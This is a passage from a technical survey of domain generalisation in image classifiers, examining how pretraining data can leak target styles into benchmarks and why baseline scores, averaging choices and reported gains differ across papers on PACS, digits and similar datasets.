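Yu and colleagues looked for signs that accuracy on a target comes from pretraining rather than from the source data. They compared two ways of training a pretrained network. Linear probing keeps the backbone fixed and fits only the final layer, while fine-tuning updates every weight, so the source data can change the features. If target accuracy came mainly from the source data, fine-tuning should give higher accuracy on the target.

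Each model was trained on all but one of a dataset's domains and tested on the remaining one, so these are multi-source results. Some backbones were pretrained on ImageNet with its class labels. Others were pretrained with MoCo, a self-supervised method that ignores the labels and trains the network to give similar features to altered copies of the same image.

| Dataset and backbone | Pretraining | Last layer only (%) | Whole network (%) |
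|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome, ResNet-18 | With labels | 62.3 | 58.5 |
| OfficeHome, ResNet-50 | With labels | 67.9 | 65.5 |
| OfficeHome, ResNet-50 | MoCo-v2 | 43.4 | 57.3 |
| OfficeHome, vision transformer | With labels | 74.1 | 73.5 |
| OfficeHome, vision transformer | MoCo-v3 | 61.0 | 68.0 |
| PACS, ResNet-50 | With labels | 67.3 | 85.3 |
| PACS, ResNet-50 | MoCo-v2 | 61.4 | 84.1 |

On OfficeHome, last-layer training did better than full training with every backbone pretrained on labels and worse with every self-supervised one. On PACS, full training did better by 18 points with labelled pretraining, but the two were almost equal when the target was photographs, at 97.7% and 97.4%.

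Last-layer training had the greatest advantage over full training on targets that resemble ImageNet. On OfficeHome's ordinary photographs, which have a Fréchet Inception distance of 57 from ImageNet, its accuracy was 5.4% higher in relative terms than that of full training. It was 1.7% lower on OfficeHome clip art, at a distance of 92, and 40.5% lower on PACS sketches, at 210. The advantage did not always shrink with distance, since product pictures are further from ImageNet than art but showed a slightly larger advantage.

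Yu and colleagues conclude that supervised pretraining leaks information about the targets. A method could then score well by preserving what the backbone learned from ImageNet, without learning anything from the source that transfers to the targets. They recommend using self-supervised pretraining or random initial weights when comparing methods.

The results show that pretraining matters a great deal, but the comparison with MoCo does not isolate the effect of having seen target-like images. MoCo-v2 learns from the same ImageNet photographs as supervised pretraining, only without the class labels, so both backbones have seen them. A low last-layer score can also mean that the features are hard for a single layer to use. SimCLR-v2, another self-supervised method, reached only 7.5% on OfficeHome with last-layer training but 53.8% with full training, so its pretraining was evidently useful.

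### Fine-tuning can damage good features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) gives another reason why training only the last layer can work better on the targets than training the whole network. Full training changes the features for inputs like those in the source but leaves them largely unchanged for other inputs. The last layer is fitted to the changed features, so it may no longer suit the unchanged ones.

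A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose the correct output is $y = 2x_1 + 2x_2$ and the network computes

$$v\,(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$$

where $v$ is the last layer and the bracket is the feature. Pretraining has set $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, so the feature is already right and the network only needs $v = 2$. Every source example has $x_2 = 0$.

Last-layer training gives $v = 2$, which is correct for all inputs. Full training that starts from $v = 0$ changes both $v$ and $b_1$, but not $b_2$, because the gradient for $b_2$ is zero whenever $x_2 = 0$. With very small steps, it ends at $v \approx 1.25$ and $b_1 \approx 1.60$. Their product is 2, so the network gets every source example right. But the coefficient of $x_2$ is only 1.25, so the network outputs 1.25 instead of 2 for the input $(0, 1)$. Stopping early would not help, because $v$ rises from 0 to 1.25 and never reaches 2.

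Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in ten tests with real images, using good pretrained features from MoCo-v2 and CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. Compared with training only the last layer, full training raised average accuracy on the training distribution from 83% to 85% but lowered it on shifted data from 66% to 59%. Training the last layer first and then the whole network was about ten points more accurate on shifted data than full training alone. In the example above, this order works because the last layer has already reached $v = 2$ when full training starts, so no error remains to change the features.

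These results show that last-layer training can do better even with features learned without labels, so its success is weaker evidence that labels leaked. Other kinds of leakage could still have occurred. The theory assumes that the pretrained features already suit the target, and Kumar and colleagues say that one way to get such features is to pretrain on data that covers both source and target. When last-layer training does better, the backbone has features that work on the target, but the comparison does not show whether they work because pretraining included similar images or because they are useful for many kinds of image.

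PACS sketches also fit this account. ImageNet features suit them poorly, so full training has less to damage and more to improve. Kumar and colleagues also found that full training can do better when the pretrained features are weaker, as with the first version of MoCo, or when source and target are very similar.

The ranking of methods also changed with the choice of pretraining. Yu and colleagues ranked ten algorithms by average accuracy over five datasets, first with supervised pretraining and then with MoCo-v2. RSC, the feature-suppressing method, rose from seventh to second, while Fishr, which seeks invariance across domains, fell from third to eighth. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over part of its training, stayed first. Many of these ranks depend on small differences in accuracy. With MoCo-v2, only 1.4 points separated fourth place from tenth. The second ranking also used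 more test domains per model on two of the datasets, so pretraining may not explain every change.

### The LAION-Natural experiment

A more direct test is to remove the target style from the pretraining data and retrain the model. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) does this with CLIP. CLIP converts images and text into vectors, using a separate part of the model for each, and is trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. It classifies an image by picking the class name whose vector is closest to the image's. It can do this without further training on labelled images, which is called zero-shot classification.

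CLIP learns from images collected across the web, including many drawings and paintings. Many researchers nevertheless took its unusually good performance on such pictures as evidence that it generalises to new domains. In earlier work, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed training images that closely resembled those in the test sets, and CLIP still performed well. This addressed sample contamination, the presence of test images or near-copies in the training data, but not domain contamination, the presence of other images in the same style. At least 6.4% of the remaining images, well over ten million, were drawings, paintings or similar pictures.

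To remove the whole style, they built a filter:

1. They started from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, and removed near-duplicates, which left about 200 million.
2. They labelled 19,000 of these images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images keep fine texture, as photographs do, while renditions have simplified or flat textures, as in most sketches and cartoons.
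3. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images and kept the rest for validation and testing.
4. They set the threshold of each classifier so that 98% of the validation images it accepted belonged to the intended class. Among the classifiers for natural images, they chose the one that found the most of them at this threshold.
5. They applied that classifier to the whole collection, which gave 57 million natural images, and called the result LAION-Natural. A second classifier picked out 16 million renditions.

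The strict filter found only 41% of the natural images in the validation set, which was acceptable because the aim was a clean dataset rather than a complete one. Two more people relabelled 3,000 test images, and the majority vote matched the original labels on 93% of them.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also used the classifiers to clean the test sets, many of which contained the wrong kind of image. For example, 111 of the 1,000 pictures in a hand-labelled sample from DomainNet's "real" domain were renditions. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images each and tested them without further training. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

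| Training images | Natural images (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| Random sample of the web images | 36.99 | 39.58 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.58 | 42.07 |

The model trained only on natural images scored less than half as high on renditions as the model trained on the random sample. It scored slightly higher on natural images, so it was not a worse model in general.

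LAION-Natural differs from a random sample in more than style, because the filter discards every ambiguous image and may reduce variety in other ways. The two mixed datasets help to rule out these other differences as the explanation for low accuracy on renditions. They went through the same kind of filtering and were the same size, but accuracy on renditions more than doubled when renditions replaced some of the natural images. Most of CLIP's success on renditions therefore depends on having renditions in its training data.

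Some real generalisation remains. The rendition test sets have at least 200 classes each, so guessing would give 0.5% or less, far below 17.81%. Natural images also helped the models learn from renditions, since models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. But 17.81% may slightly overstate performance on an unseen style. In the held-out test set, 95% of the images that the filter accepted were natural. At that rate, nearly three million images in LAION-Natural could be renditions or ambiguous.

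This is a single-source experiment at a very large scale, if natural images count as one domain. It tests ordinary CLIP training, so it leaves open how much a method designed for domain generalisation could recover. All the CLIP models used the same vision transformer, ViT-B/32, and learned from between 4 million and 57 million images. Across that range, the natural-only models scored around 40% as high on most rendition sets as the models trained on random samples, which gives no sign that more photographs close the gap. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold for larger datasets and other architectures but did not test this.

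They also checked how far ImageNet has the same problem. Their classifiers marked between 0.4% and 1.18% of its training images as renditions, or roughly 5,000 to 15,000 pictures, which is more than the 3,929 sketches in PACS. But when they trained ResNet-50s on natural images from ImageNet and on equally large random samples of it, they found no significant difference on any test set. The photograph-only rule is therefore reasonable for networks pretrained on ImageNet, but a network pretrained on unfiltered web images has seen many styles, whatever its source domain.

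### Whether pretraining explains good results

CLIP's exposure to renditions does not by itself explain how well domain generalisation methods perform when they start from CLIP and then train on source data. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) trained on several source domains at a time and measured each target image's similarity to the closest image in the pretraining data. This similarity only weakly predicted accuracy after source training.

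A second measure worked much better. The alignment score is the cosine similarity between the vector $f_I(x)$ of an image and the vector $f_T(t)$ of its correct class name, measured before source training:

$$s(x,t) = \frac{\langle f_I(x), f_T(t)\rangle}{\|f_I(x)\|\,\|f_T(t)\|}$$

Teterwak and colleagues discarded images scoring below 0.15, many of which were mislabelled, and those scoring above 0.4, which often contained the class name as text. They split the rest at 0.21 into poorly aligned and well-aligned images. The table gives accuracy averaged over five datasets. CLIPood keeps the network close to its pretrained state, and the last row shows results for a model that was also trained on labelled target data.

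| Accuracy (%) | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without source training | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Training that includes the target | 91.0 | 75.8 |

CLIPood scored 27.6 points lower on poorly aligned images than on well-aligned ones. The model trained on the target also scored 15.2 points lower, so these images are probably harder in themselves, and lack of pretraining cannot account for the whole drop. In TerraIncognita, however, the model trained on the target scored 83.2% even on poorly aligned images, while CLIPood scored 19.9%. Those images contain enough information to identify most of the animals, but CLIPood did not learn from the other cameras how to use it.

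Ordinary training on the sources made CLIP less accurate on average, by about eight points on well-aligned images. Kumar and colleagues described similar damage, but their remedy of training the last layer first raised the average accuracy over the complete datasets only from 65.5% to 66.3%.

Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit the backbone's existing knowledge. The evidence supports a strong dependence on the backbone, but the alignment score does not show where that knowledge came from. The score uses the correct label of each test image, so it comes close to measuring whether CLIP already recognised the image, and images with high scores unsurprisingly remain easy. A score could be high because the pretraining data contained similar pictures or because CLIP generalised from different ones. Only an experiment that changes the pretraining data, as LAION-Natural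 did, can distinguish between these explanations.

### Removing a domain after pretraining

Retraining a large model without a particular style takes a lot of compute, so *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* tries to make a pretrained CLIP forget one instead. It trains CLIP on 595,000 captioned images to preserve its general abilities, while also training it to produce features that do not distinguish DomainNet images from random noise. Accuracy on DomainNet sketches fell to 45.5%, compared with 57.2% after training on the captioned images alone.

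The removal was incomplete, since the model still labelled 45.5% of sketches correctly. It also affected more than sketches, lowering accuracy on ImageNet from 52.0% to 48.8%. Unlearning is therefore a rougher test than training on filtered data, although it takes much less compute.

The next test used ImageNet as the only labelled source and 33 other datasets as targets. After unlearning, CLIP averaged 45.5% on the targets without source training and 43.6% after ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet. Results after fine-tuning were generally worse on targets further from ImageNet. In experiments with the original CLIP, the correlation between distance and performance was -0.76. But that distance combined the appearance of the images with the novelty of the class names, and appearance alone had a correlation of only -0.10. The definition of single-source domain generalisation excludes new classes,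 but many of the targets have classes that ImageNet lacks, so much of the difficulty may come from those classes rather than from new kinds of image.

The same problem arises outside image recognition. Time-series foundation models are large models pretrained on many sequences of measurements to forecast others. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) tested several of them on data recorded after they were trained, so the test samples could not have been in their training data. The largest advantage in the study still occurred on the domain that made up most of one model's pretraining data, and only models of that family had it. Nobody retrained the models without that domain, so this is only an association. The result suggests that benchmarks need to hold out whole domains as well as later dates, which is possible only if developers disclose what their pretraining data contain.

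### Training images from a text-to-image generator

Pretraining can also enter through the training images. Xu and colleagues use a pretrained diffusion model, which turns written descriptions into pictures, to enlarge a single source. Their method works as follows:

1. For each class, learn a prompt, a vector that takes the place of the class name in "a photo of a …", from the source images.
2. Start a list of styles with a few named ones, such as watercolour and oil painting.
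3. Learn a further style prompt that gives images unlike those styles but still recognisable as the right class.
4. Add the new style to the list and repeat, so that each style has to differ from all the earlier ones.
5. Train a ResNet on the source images and the generated images together.

Like the adversarial augmentation of Volpi and colleagues, the method searches for images unlike those it already has. But adversarial augmentation starts from a source image and changes its pixels by gradient ascent, whereas a diffusion model can generate a cartoon because it was trained on images from outside the source data.

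Xu and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time on PACS. Each column of the table gives the accuracy for one source, averaged over the other three styles.

| Training images | Photographs (%) | Art (%) | Cartoons (%) | Sketches (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 34.00 | 58.60 | 66.40 | 27.50 | 46.60 |
| Plus images from "a photo of a [class]" | 40.23 | 59.17 | 68.80 | 66.91 | 58.78 |
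| With learned class prompts and named styles | 55.55 | 68.87 | 71.56 | 69.36 | 66.34 |
| With one learned style | 58.72 | 69.00 | 75.61 | 77.55 | 70.22 |
| Complete method | 62.12 | 69.84 | 78.57 | 80.34 | 72.72 |

The second row shows the effect of prompting the generator for photographs, without learned prompts or a search for new styles. This raised accuracy by 39 points when the source was sketches and by 6 when it was photographs. For a model trained on sketches, photographs are one of the targets, so the generator supplied labelled examples in a target style. Prompting for photographs accounts for nearly half of the method's average gain over ERM.

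With photographs as the source, the largest gain came in the third row, which adds the learned class prompts and the named styles. Watercolours and oil paintings probably resemble the art images in PACS. The exact choice of styles mattered little, since starting from printmaking, line art and pastel gave an average of 72.57%. This is evidence that the styles were not carefully tuned to PACS, but all the lists contain artistic styles that the generator had already learned.

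The complete method has a higher average than the best earlier method that Xu and colleagues list, which reached 71.12%. The lead comes mainly from training on sketches, where the complete method scored 80.34% against 62.94%. It did worse than the earlier method when trained on art or cartoons, and led by only two points when trained on photographs, so the improvement would look much smaller under the photograph-only rule.

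Generated images can also help when the domains do not differ in artistic style. On VLCS, whose domains are all collections of photographs, adding plain generated photographs raised the average from 61.95% to 68.28%, and the complete method reached 73.37%. This is useful to someone with few images, but a classifier trained this way has learned indirectly from the generator's data, so its score does not measure what can be learned from one source alone.

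The unlearning experiments raise a similar issue. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* also proposes a training method that uses 4,096 generated pictures in 512 styles, such as pixel art. These pictures may have restored some of the knowledge of DomainNet that unlearning had removed from CLIP. However, they had no class labels, and learning to describe their styles raised average accuracy only from 49.0% to 49.1%. The complete method, which also trains the network to keep style out of its class predictions, reached 52.1%.

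### Does pretraining spoil the test?

One position is that if the backbone or generator has already learned from the target style, good accuracy on that target is not evidence that the method can cope with an unseen domain. Giving every method the same backbone does not fully solve the problem, because some methods may benefit more from its pretraining than others. On PACS, for example, RSC scored slightly below ERM with supervised pretraining but 1.8 points above it with MoCo-v2. RSC's score with MoCo-v2 has a standard error of 1.9 points, so chance could explain the reversal, but one backbone is too few to establish an advantage this small.

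The opposing view is that any realistic system would use pretraining. Few people who need an image classifier would start from random weights when a pretrained network is freely available. Teterwak and colleagues keep CLIP for this reason, and propose reporting results separately for images it already handles well and images it does not. Yu and colleagues partly agree. They say that anyone who only wants high target accuracy should use the strongest pretrained weights, and they note that PACS and VLCS are too small for training from scratch. When Efthymiadis and colleagues trained on NICO++ without pretraining, ERM labelled less than a quarter of the images correctly. A method that improves such a weak model may not improve a strong one.

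These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different claims. To show that a training method produces generalisation, a paper needs a comparison using a backbone that has not seen the target style, or at least several backbones with different pretraining. A paper claiming that a complete system works on a target does not need this comparison, but it should state what data the backbone and any generator were trained on and, where possible, report the backbone's accuracy on the target before source training.

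Users need a test that is as unfamiliar to the system as their own data will be. A hospital choosing a tumour classifier has no reason to object to a backbone pretrained on other laboratories' slides. But if pretraining included slides from the test hospitals and none from the hospital choosing the classifier, the reported accuracy would probably be higher than that hospital would get.

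## Why scores from different papers are hard to compare

Besides pretraining, two papers that both report accuracy on PACS can differ in backbone, source domain, averaging, selection rule and number of training runs. Comparing their ERM baselines is a simple check, because papers that test ERM under the same conditions should get about the same score. If the ERM scores differ by more than chance would explain, the conditions must differ, and the scores of the papers' new methods are not directly comparable.

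### Seven papers side by side

The table below covers seven papers, six of which have appeared in earlier sections. The seventh, *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2025), introduces GENIE, an optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes to a network's weights). GENIE rescales these changes so that a few weights do not dominate training. The paper compares GENIE with two standard optimisers, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam. Adam adapts the step size for each weight.

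The number of runs refers to each paper's own method, except in the first row, where it refers to ERM. The ERM average in that row is calculated from the four separate scores.

| Paper | Backbone; pretraining | Source | Targets | Average over | Selection rule | Runs | ERM (%) | Method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volpi and colleagues, 2018 | Small convolutional network; not stated | MNIST | Four digit sets | 4 targets | None, 44 settings reported | 10 | 50.7 | One score per setting |
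| Qiao and colleagues, 2020 | Small convolutional network; not stated | MNIST | Four digit sets | 4 targets | Best accuracy, data not stated | Not stated | 49.29 | 59.49 |
| Efthymiadis and colleagues, 2024 | LeNet; not stated | MNIST | Four digit sets | 4 targets | Augmented validation | 30 | 52.00 | 82.61 |
| Heidari and colleagues, 2026 | LeNet; not stated | MNIST | Four digit sets | 4 targets | Not stated | 5 | 49.3 | 82.7 |
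| Efthymiadis and colleagues, 2024 | ResNet-18; ImageNet | PACS photographs | Other three styles | 3 targets | Augmented validation | 30 | 38.90 | 65.85 |
| Heidari and colleagues, 2026 | ResNet-18; ImageNet | PACS photographs | Other three styles | 3 targets | Not stated | 5 | Not stated | 65.3 |
| Cho and colleagues, 2025 | ResNet-50; ImageNet | Each PACS style in turn | Other three styles | 12 pairs | Source validation | 3 for each of 20 splits | 64.3 with Adam, 49.5 with SGD | 69.5 |
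| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | ResNet-18; not stated | Each PACS style in turn | Other three styles | 12 pairs | Not stated | 10 | 57.80 | 69.46 |
| Xu and colleagues, 2026 | ResNet-18; ImageNet | Each PACS style in turn | Other three styles | 12 pairs | Not stated | 5 | 49.34 | 72.72 |

Four of the seven papers do not say which data they used to choose a model. Heidari and colleagues plot how four settings of their method, BiSDG, affect its accuracy on SYN, one of the targets. Their experiments use the values that score best in these plots. The paper does not say whether they chose the values from the plots, which would be oracle selection.

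### Baselines that should agree

On digits, the ERM averages in the table run from 49.29% to 52.00%, and Cheng and colleagues, who used the same source and targets, listed 53.50%. The 49.3% in Heidari and colleagues' paper is almost certainly a copy of the 49.29% that Qiao and colleagues reported, rather than an independent confirmation, because the two papers give the same score on all four targets to the nearest tenth of a point. Efthymiadis and colleagues also took their ERM score from an earlier paper.

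A baseline score copied from another paper reflects that paper's training recipe. Qiao and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps with 32 images in each. Heidari and colleagues trained BiSDG with the same batch size for 50 passes through 10,000 images, or about 15,600 steps. Some of the 33 points between ERM and BiSDG could therefore come from longer training. A four-point difference between baselines cannot explain most of a gain that large, but it is far larger than the 0.1-point gap between BiSDG and the method of Efthymiadis and colleagues.

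The baselines differ more on PACS. With photographs as the source, Efthymiadis and colleagues quote an average ERM score of 46.39% for AlexNet, but their own run of ERM averaged 43.46%. The scores on art are close, at 54.43% and 54.30%, but their own run scored 5.5 points lower on cartoons and 3.2 points lower on sketches.

The quoted ERM score for ResNet-18 is only 38.90%, although the network is newer than AlexNet and much more accurate on ImageNet. Its scores are 10 points higher than the quoted AlexNet scores on art, but 19 points lower on cartoons and 13 points lower on sketches. The difference could be real, since a network that is better at using photographic texture may lose more accuracy when that texture disappears. However, for the same network and source, Xu and colleagues list 33.65% and Zhang and colleagues list 45.92%. Those two ERM scores differ by more than the quoted scores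 for ResNet-18 and AlexNet do.

With each style as the source in turn, ERM on ResNet-18 averages 49.34% in one paper, 54.30% in another and 57.80% in a third. Chen and colleagues, who developed the test-time method ITTA, reported 65.0%, which is higher than the scores of four of the twelve earlier methods that Efthymiadis and colleagues compare with their own on this test. Xu and colleagues report two different baseline scores, 49.34% in their main comparison and 46.60% in the experiment that adds the parts of their method one at a time.

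Differences in training length may explain part of this. Going by the batch sizes and numbers of epochs in the papers, Xu and colleagues train on the PACS photographs for about 1,300 steps, Heidari and colleagues for about 2,600, Zhang and colleagues for about 5,200 and Efthymiadis and colleagues for about 7,000. The papers do not always make clear whether ERM had the same schedule as the new method.

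The problem affects hospital images as well as drawings and digits. On Camelyon17, Efthymiadis and colleagues quote 86.42% for ERM, the plain baseline, but it reached 78.73% when they trained it themselves and tuned it by source validation. Their selected method scored 93.56%, which is 7.1 points above the quoted baseline and 14.8 above their own.

Some disagreements are probably copying errors. For RSC, the feature-suppressing method, Xu and colleagues list 41.60% with photographs as the source and 56.20% with sketches, whereas Zhang and colleagues list the same two numbers the other way round. Swapping them doesn't change the average over the four sources, so the error can't be detected from the average. But it does change how RSC compares with the photograph baseline of Zhang and colleagues: RSC is 10 points above it at 56.20% and 4 points below it at 41.60%.

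Zhang and colleagues also give two scores for Volpi's method trained on photographs, 52.36% in their main comparison and 40.71% in a later one. Adding their optimiser, LEAwareSGD, to Volpi's method gave 51.94%, which is 11.2 points above the lower score but 0.4 points below the higher one.

### How the size of a gain depends on the comparison

GENIE beats SGD by 20.0 points on PACS but beats Adam by only 5.2. SGD is not always the weaker of those two baselines, since it beats Adam by 4.2 points on VLCS. On OfficeHome, GENIE scored 58.6%, lower than the 59.2% scored by SAM, an optimiser that looks for weights around which the loss stays low. A paper that compared GENIE only with SGD would report a large gain on every dataset.

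A single failed training run can also inflate the gap between two averages. Cho and colleagues report that RSC averaged 35.5% over four datasets with Adam and 56.1% with GENIE. On OfficeHome, RSC with Adam scored 2.1%, barely above the 1.5% expected from guessing among 65 classes. Leaving out OfficeHome reduces GENIE's advantage from 20.6 points to 10.0.

Gains reported as percentages are also hard to compare, because some are relative and others are in percentage points. Cho and colleagues say that GENIE outperformed Adam by 5.69% in their multi-source experiments, where average accuracy was 63.3% with Adam and 66.9% with GENIE. The difference is 3.6 percentage points, which is a relative gain of 5.69%.

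The headline claim for L2D, which generates new styles, was an improvement of "up to 25.14%" over earlier single-source methods. The largest improvement on any one of the digit targets was 20.3 points, on SVHN. The 25.14% seems to be the relative gain in average accuracy across the digit targets, which rose about 15 points, from 59.5% to 74.46%.

A gain reported as "up to" some figure may also not be typical. Zhang and colleagues report an improvement of up to 9.47% on PACS. This is LEAwareSGD's lead over AdvST, the best-performing of the earlier adversarial methods they combined with it, when both train on a tenth of the source data. The lead falls to 6.26 points with half the data and 2.40 with all of it. The largest gain may matter to someone with few images, but it does not describe the usual benchmark, which uses all the source data.

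The gain also depends on the choice of source. The next table gives each method's lead, in percentage points, over the ERM score reported in the same paper. The first four columns each show one source, and the last shows their average.

| Gain over ERM | Photographs | Art | Cartoons | Sketches | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efthymiadis and colleagues | 27.0 | 11.9 | 6.5 | 19.0 | 16.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 19.1 | 8.7 | 3.6 | 16.6 | 11.7 |
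| Xu and colleagues | 28.5 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 46.2 | 23.4 |

All three methods look better when photographs are the only source. There are good reasons to use only photographs with a network pretrained on ImageNet, but a reader cannot compare a gain from one source with an average over four sources.

Raw scores can mislead in the same way. BiSDG's 65.3% on PACS looks four points worse than LEAwareSGD's 69.46%, but BiSDG's score is for training on photographs alone. When trained on photographs, LEAwareSGD scored 65.05%, so the two are almost equal. Both papers also report AdvST, which allows an indirect comparison. BiSDG beat it by 1.2 points and LEAwareSGD by 2.6, which puts LEAwareSGD ahead again. However, this comparison is only as reliable as the two AdvST scores, 64.1% and 62.47%, which differ by more than the two methods do.

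Papers can report different averages even when the underlying scores are identical. Qiao and colleagues tested ERM on the 19 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity and got a mean of 56.15%. The L2D evaluation used 15 of these corruptions and averaged within four families (weather, blur, noise and digital effects) before averaging across the families. Applying that method to Qiao and colleagues' scores gives 54.08%, exactly the ERM score in the L2D results. The two-point gap between the papers therefore comes only from which corruptions they include and how they average them.

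### More runs do not replace more domains

Repeated runs show how much a score varies with the random starting weights and the order of the training images. They say nothing about how much the score would change with different targets. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation of a method's true gain from one target to another, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its average gain from run to run, then with $k$ targets and $n$ runs

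$$\text{standard error}^2 \approx \frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

More runs reduce only the second term. On digits, BiSDG beat AdvST by 2.6 points on SVHN, 5.4 on MNIST-M, 1.7 on SYN and 1.2 on USPS, an average of 2.7. The standard deviations that Heidari and colleagues report imply a standard error from runs of at most about 0.35, assuming five runs for both methods, so variation between runs alone almost certainly does not explain the lead.

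The gains on the four targets have a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so their average has a standard error of 0.94. If the targets were a random sample of domains, a 95% interval for the average gain on new domains would run from -0.3 to 5.7 points. Five hundred runs on the same four targets would leave this uncertainty almost unchanged, while sixteen targets with the same spread would halve the standard error. These digit datasets are not a random sample, so the interval only illustrates the scale of the problem. It doesn't cast doubt on BiSDG's lead on these four datasets.

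The contrast between variation across runs and variation across styles is sharper for Efthymiadis and colleagues. They trained on the PACS photographs thirty times, enough to estimate their average score to within about a tenth of a point. Their lead over the quoted ERM scores is 4 points on art, 31 on cartoons and 45 on sketches, so the average lead is a poor guide to the lead on a fourth style.

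Variation between runs matters when one method leads another by only a small margin. Cho and colleagues tested CORAL, a method that makes the feature statistics of different source domains alike. With only one source there is nothing to align, so CORAL should reduce to ERM. When the optimiser was Adam or SGD, CORAL and ERM had identical scores on all four datasets. When it was GENIE, adding CORAL changed the scores by between 0.7 and 2.2 points, sometimes up and sometimes down, and many published leads are no larger than that. CORAL can hardly have caused these changes, so they probably come from chance or from the hyperparameter search.

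### Effective robustness

A better backbone or longer training often raises accuracy on the source and the target together. Effective robustness tries to remove this general improvement by measuring how far a model's target accuracy exceeds what its source accuracy predicts. A researcher trains many ordinary models, fits a curve $\beta$ that predicts their target accuracy from their source accuracy, and calculates for a new model $h$

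$$\text{effective robustness}(h) = A_T(h) - \beta(A_S(h))$$

Here $A_S$ is accuracy on held-out source data and $A_T$ is accuracy on the target. Researchers often transform both accuracies first, for example to $\log(a/(1-a))$, because this makes the relation closer to a straight line.

Suppose the target accuracy of ordinary models rises linearly with their source accuracy, from 40% at 80% source accuracy to 55% at 90%. Each extra point on the source then predicts 1.5 more on the target. A model with 94% on the source and 62% on the target is one point above the 61% predicted by this relation, while a model with 84% and 52% is six points above the predicted 46%. The second model is more interesting to someone studying how training affects generalisation, because it departs further from the usual relation. The first is still the better choice for labelling target images, because it gets ten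 more in every hundred right.

A model's effective robustness can rise just because its source accuracy falls. If the second model's source accuracy fell to 80% while its target accuracy stayed at 52%, its effective robustness would double to 12 points.

Qiao and colleagues use a related measure for CIFAR-10-C that has the same weakness. They divide the rise in a model's error from clean to corrupted images by the corresponding rise for ERM, and average over the corruptions. ERM scores 1 and M-ADA scores 0.77, and lower scores are better. Suppose ERM's error goes from 5% on clean images to 45% on corrupted ones, and a new method's goes from 15% to 45%. The new method would score 0.75, although it is worse on clean images and no better on corrupted ones. Qiao and colleagues avoid this problem by also reporting the ratio of M-ADA's error on corrupted images to ERM's, which is 0.82.

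Effective robustness also depends on the models used to fit the curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained one CLIP model on a random sample of web images and another on natural images only. The first scored almost 22 points higher on drawings and similar pictures. Its effective robustness would be at least that large against a rising curve fitted to natural-only models, because its training data included drawings.

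This calculation is hardly possible on PACS photographs because the validation set is so small that classifying one more picture correctly raises source accuracy by 0.6 points. If the curve has a slope of 5 near the top, that one picture raises the predicted target accuracy by 3 points. Tables comparing methods on PACS also usually omit source accuracy.

### Common code, fixed backbones and new baselines

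The most direct remedy is to run every method in the same code. This removes many accidental differences in image size, data splits and averaging, but it does not guarantee that baseline scores will match. Cho et al. and Enomoto both followed DomainBed, using a pretrained ResNet-50, validating on source data and taking each domain in turn as the source.

| ERM accuracy (%) | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | Average |
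|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues, with Adam | 64.3 | 56.2 | 50.7 | 33.5 | 51.2 |
| Enomoto | 56.3 | 60.6 | 53.4 | 32.2 | 50.6 |

The averages are close, but the scores on PACS differ by eight points, a difference that the averages alone would hide. Even papers that use common code therefore need to report their exact settings and the score for each dataset.

Using the same backbone for every method prevents gains from a better network being credited to a new method, but the ranking may hold only for that network. Zhang and colleagues compared two single-source methods, AdvST and PSDG, on five sizes of ResNet. On PACS the two were almost equal with ResNet-18, but AdvST led by 1.4 points with ResNet-34 and PSDG led by 2.6 with ResNet-50. LEAwareSGD beat the better of the two by 0.5 to 3.3 points. Testing on two or three backbones, preferably with different pretraining, takes more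 computation but shows whether a ranking depends on the network.

Rerunning the baselines is the best way to avoid the problems of copied numbers, provided they get the same care as the new method. For Mini-DomainNet, Efthymiadis and colleagues ran four earlier methods with the original code. They tuned the number of epochs and the learning rate and left the other settings as published. Their own method beat the best of these by 5.5 points, but they had chosen among several variants of it by augmented validation, so it probably still had a tuning advantage. Equal tuning budgets would make the comparison fairer, although a method with more hyperparameters needs a larger budget.

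Testing each trained model on several targets makes better use of the same computation, and it helps most when the paper reports every score. Xu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both give one number for each PACS source, averaged over three targets, so readers cannot tell whether a gain comes from sketches alone. Reporting the scores for all twelve source-target pairs would take a few more lines and let readers weight the targets by their own needs.

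### The objection that a shared protocol takes sides

Any shared protocol has to fix choices, such as training length, that suit some methods better than others. DomainBed trains for 5,000 steps on most datasets, and Cho and colleagues also tried longer training in their multi-source experiments.

| Accuracy on OfficeHome (%) | 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 15,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 51.3 | 62.5 | 63.9 |
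| Adam | 63.6 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| GENIE | 70.0 | 69.2 | 69.1 |

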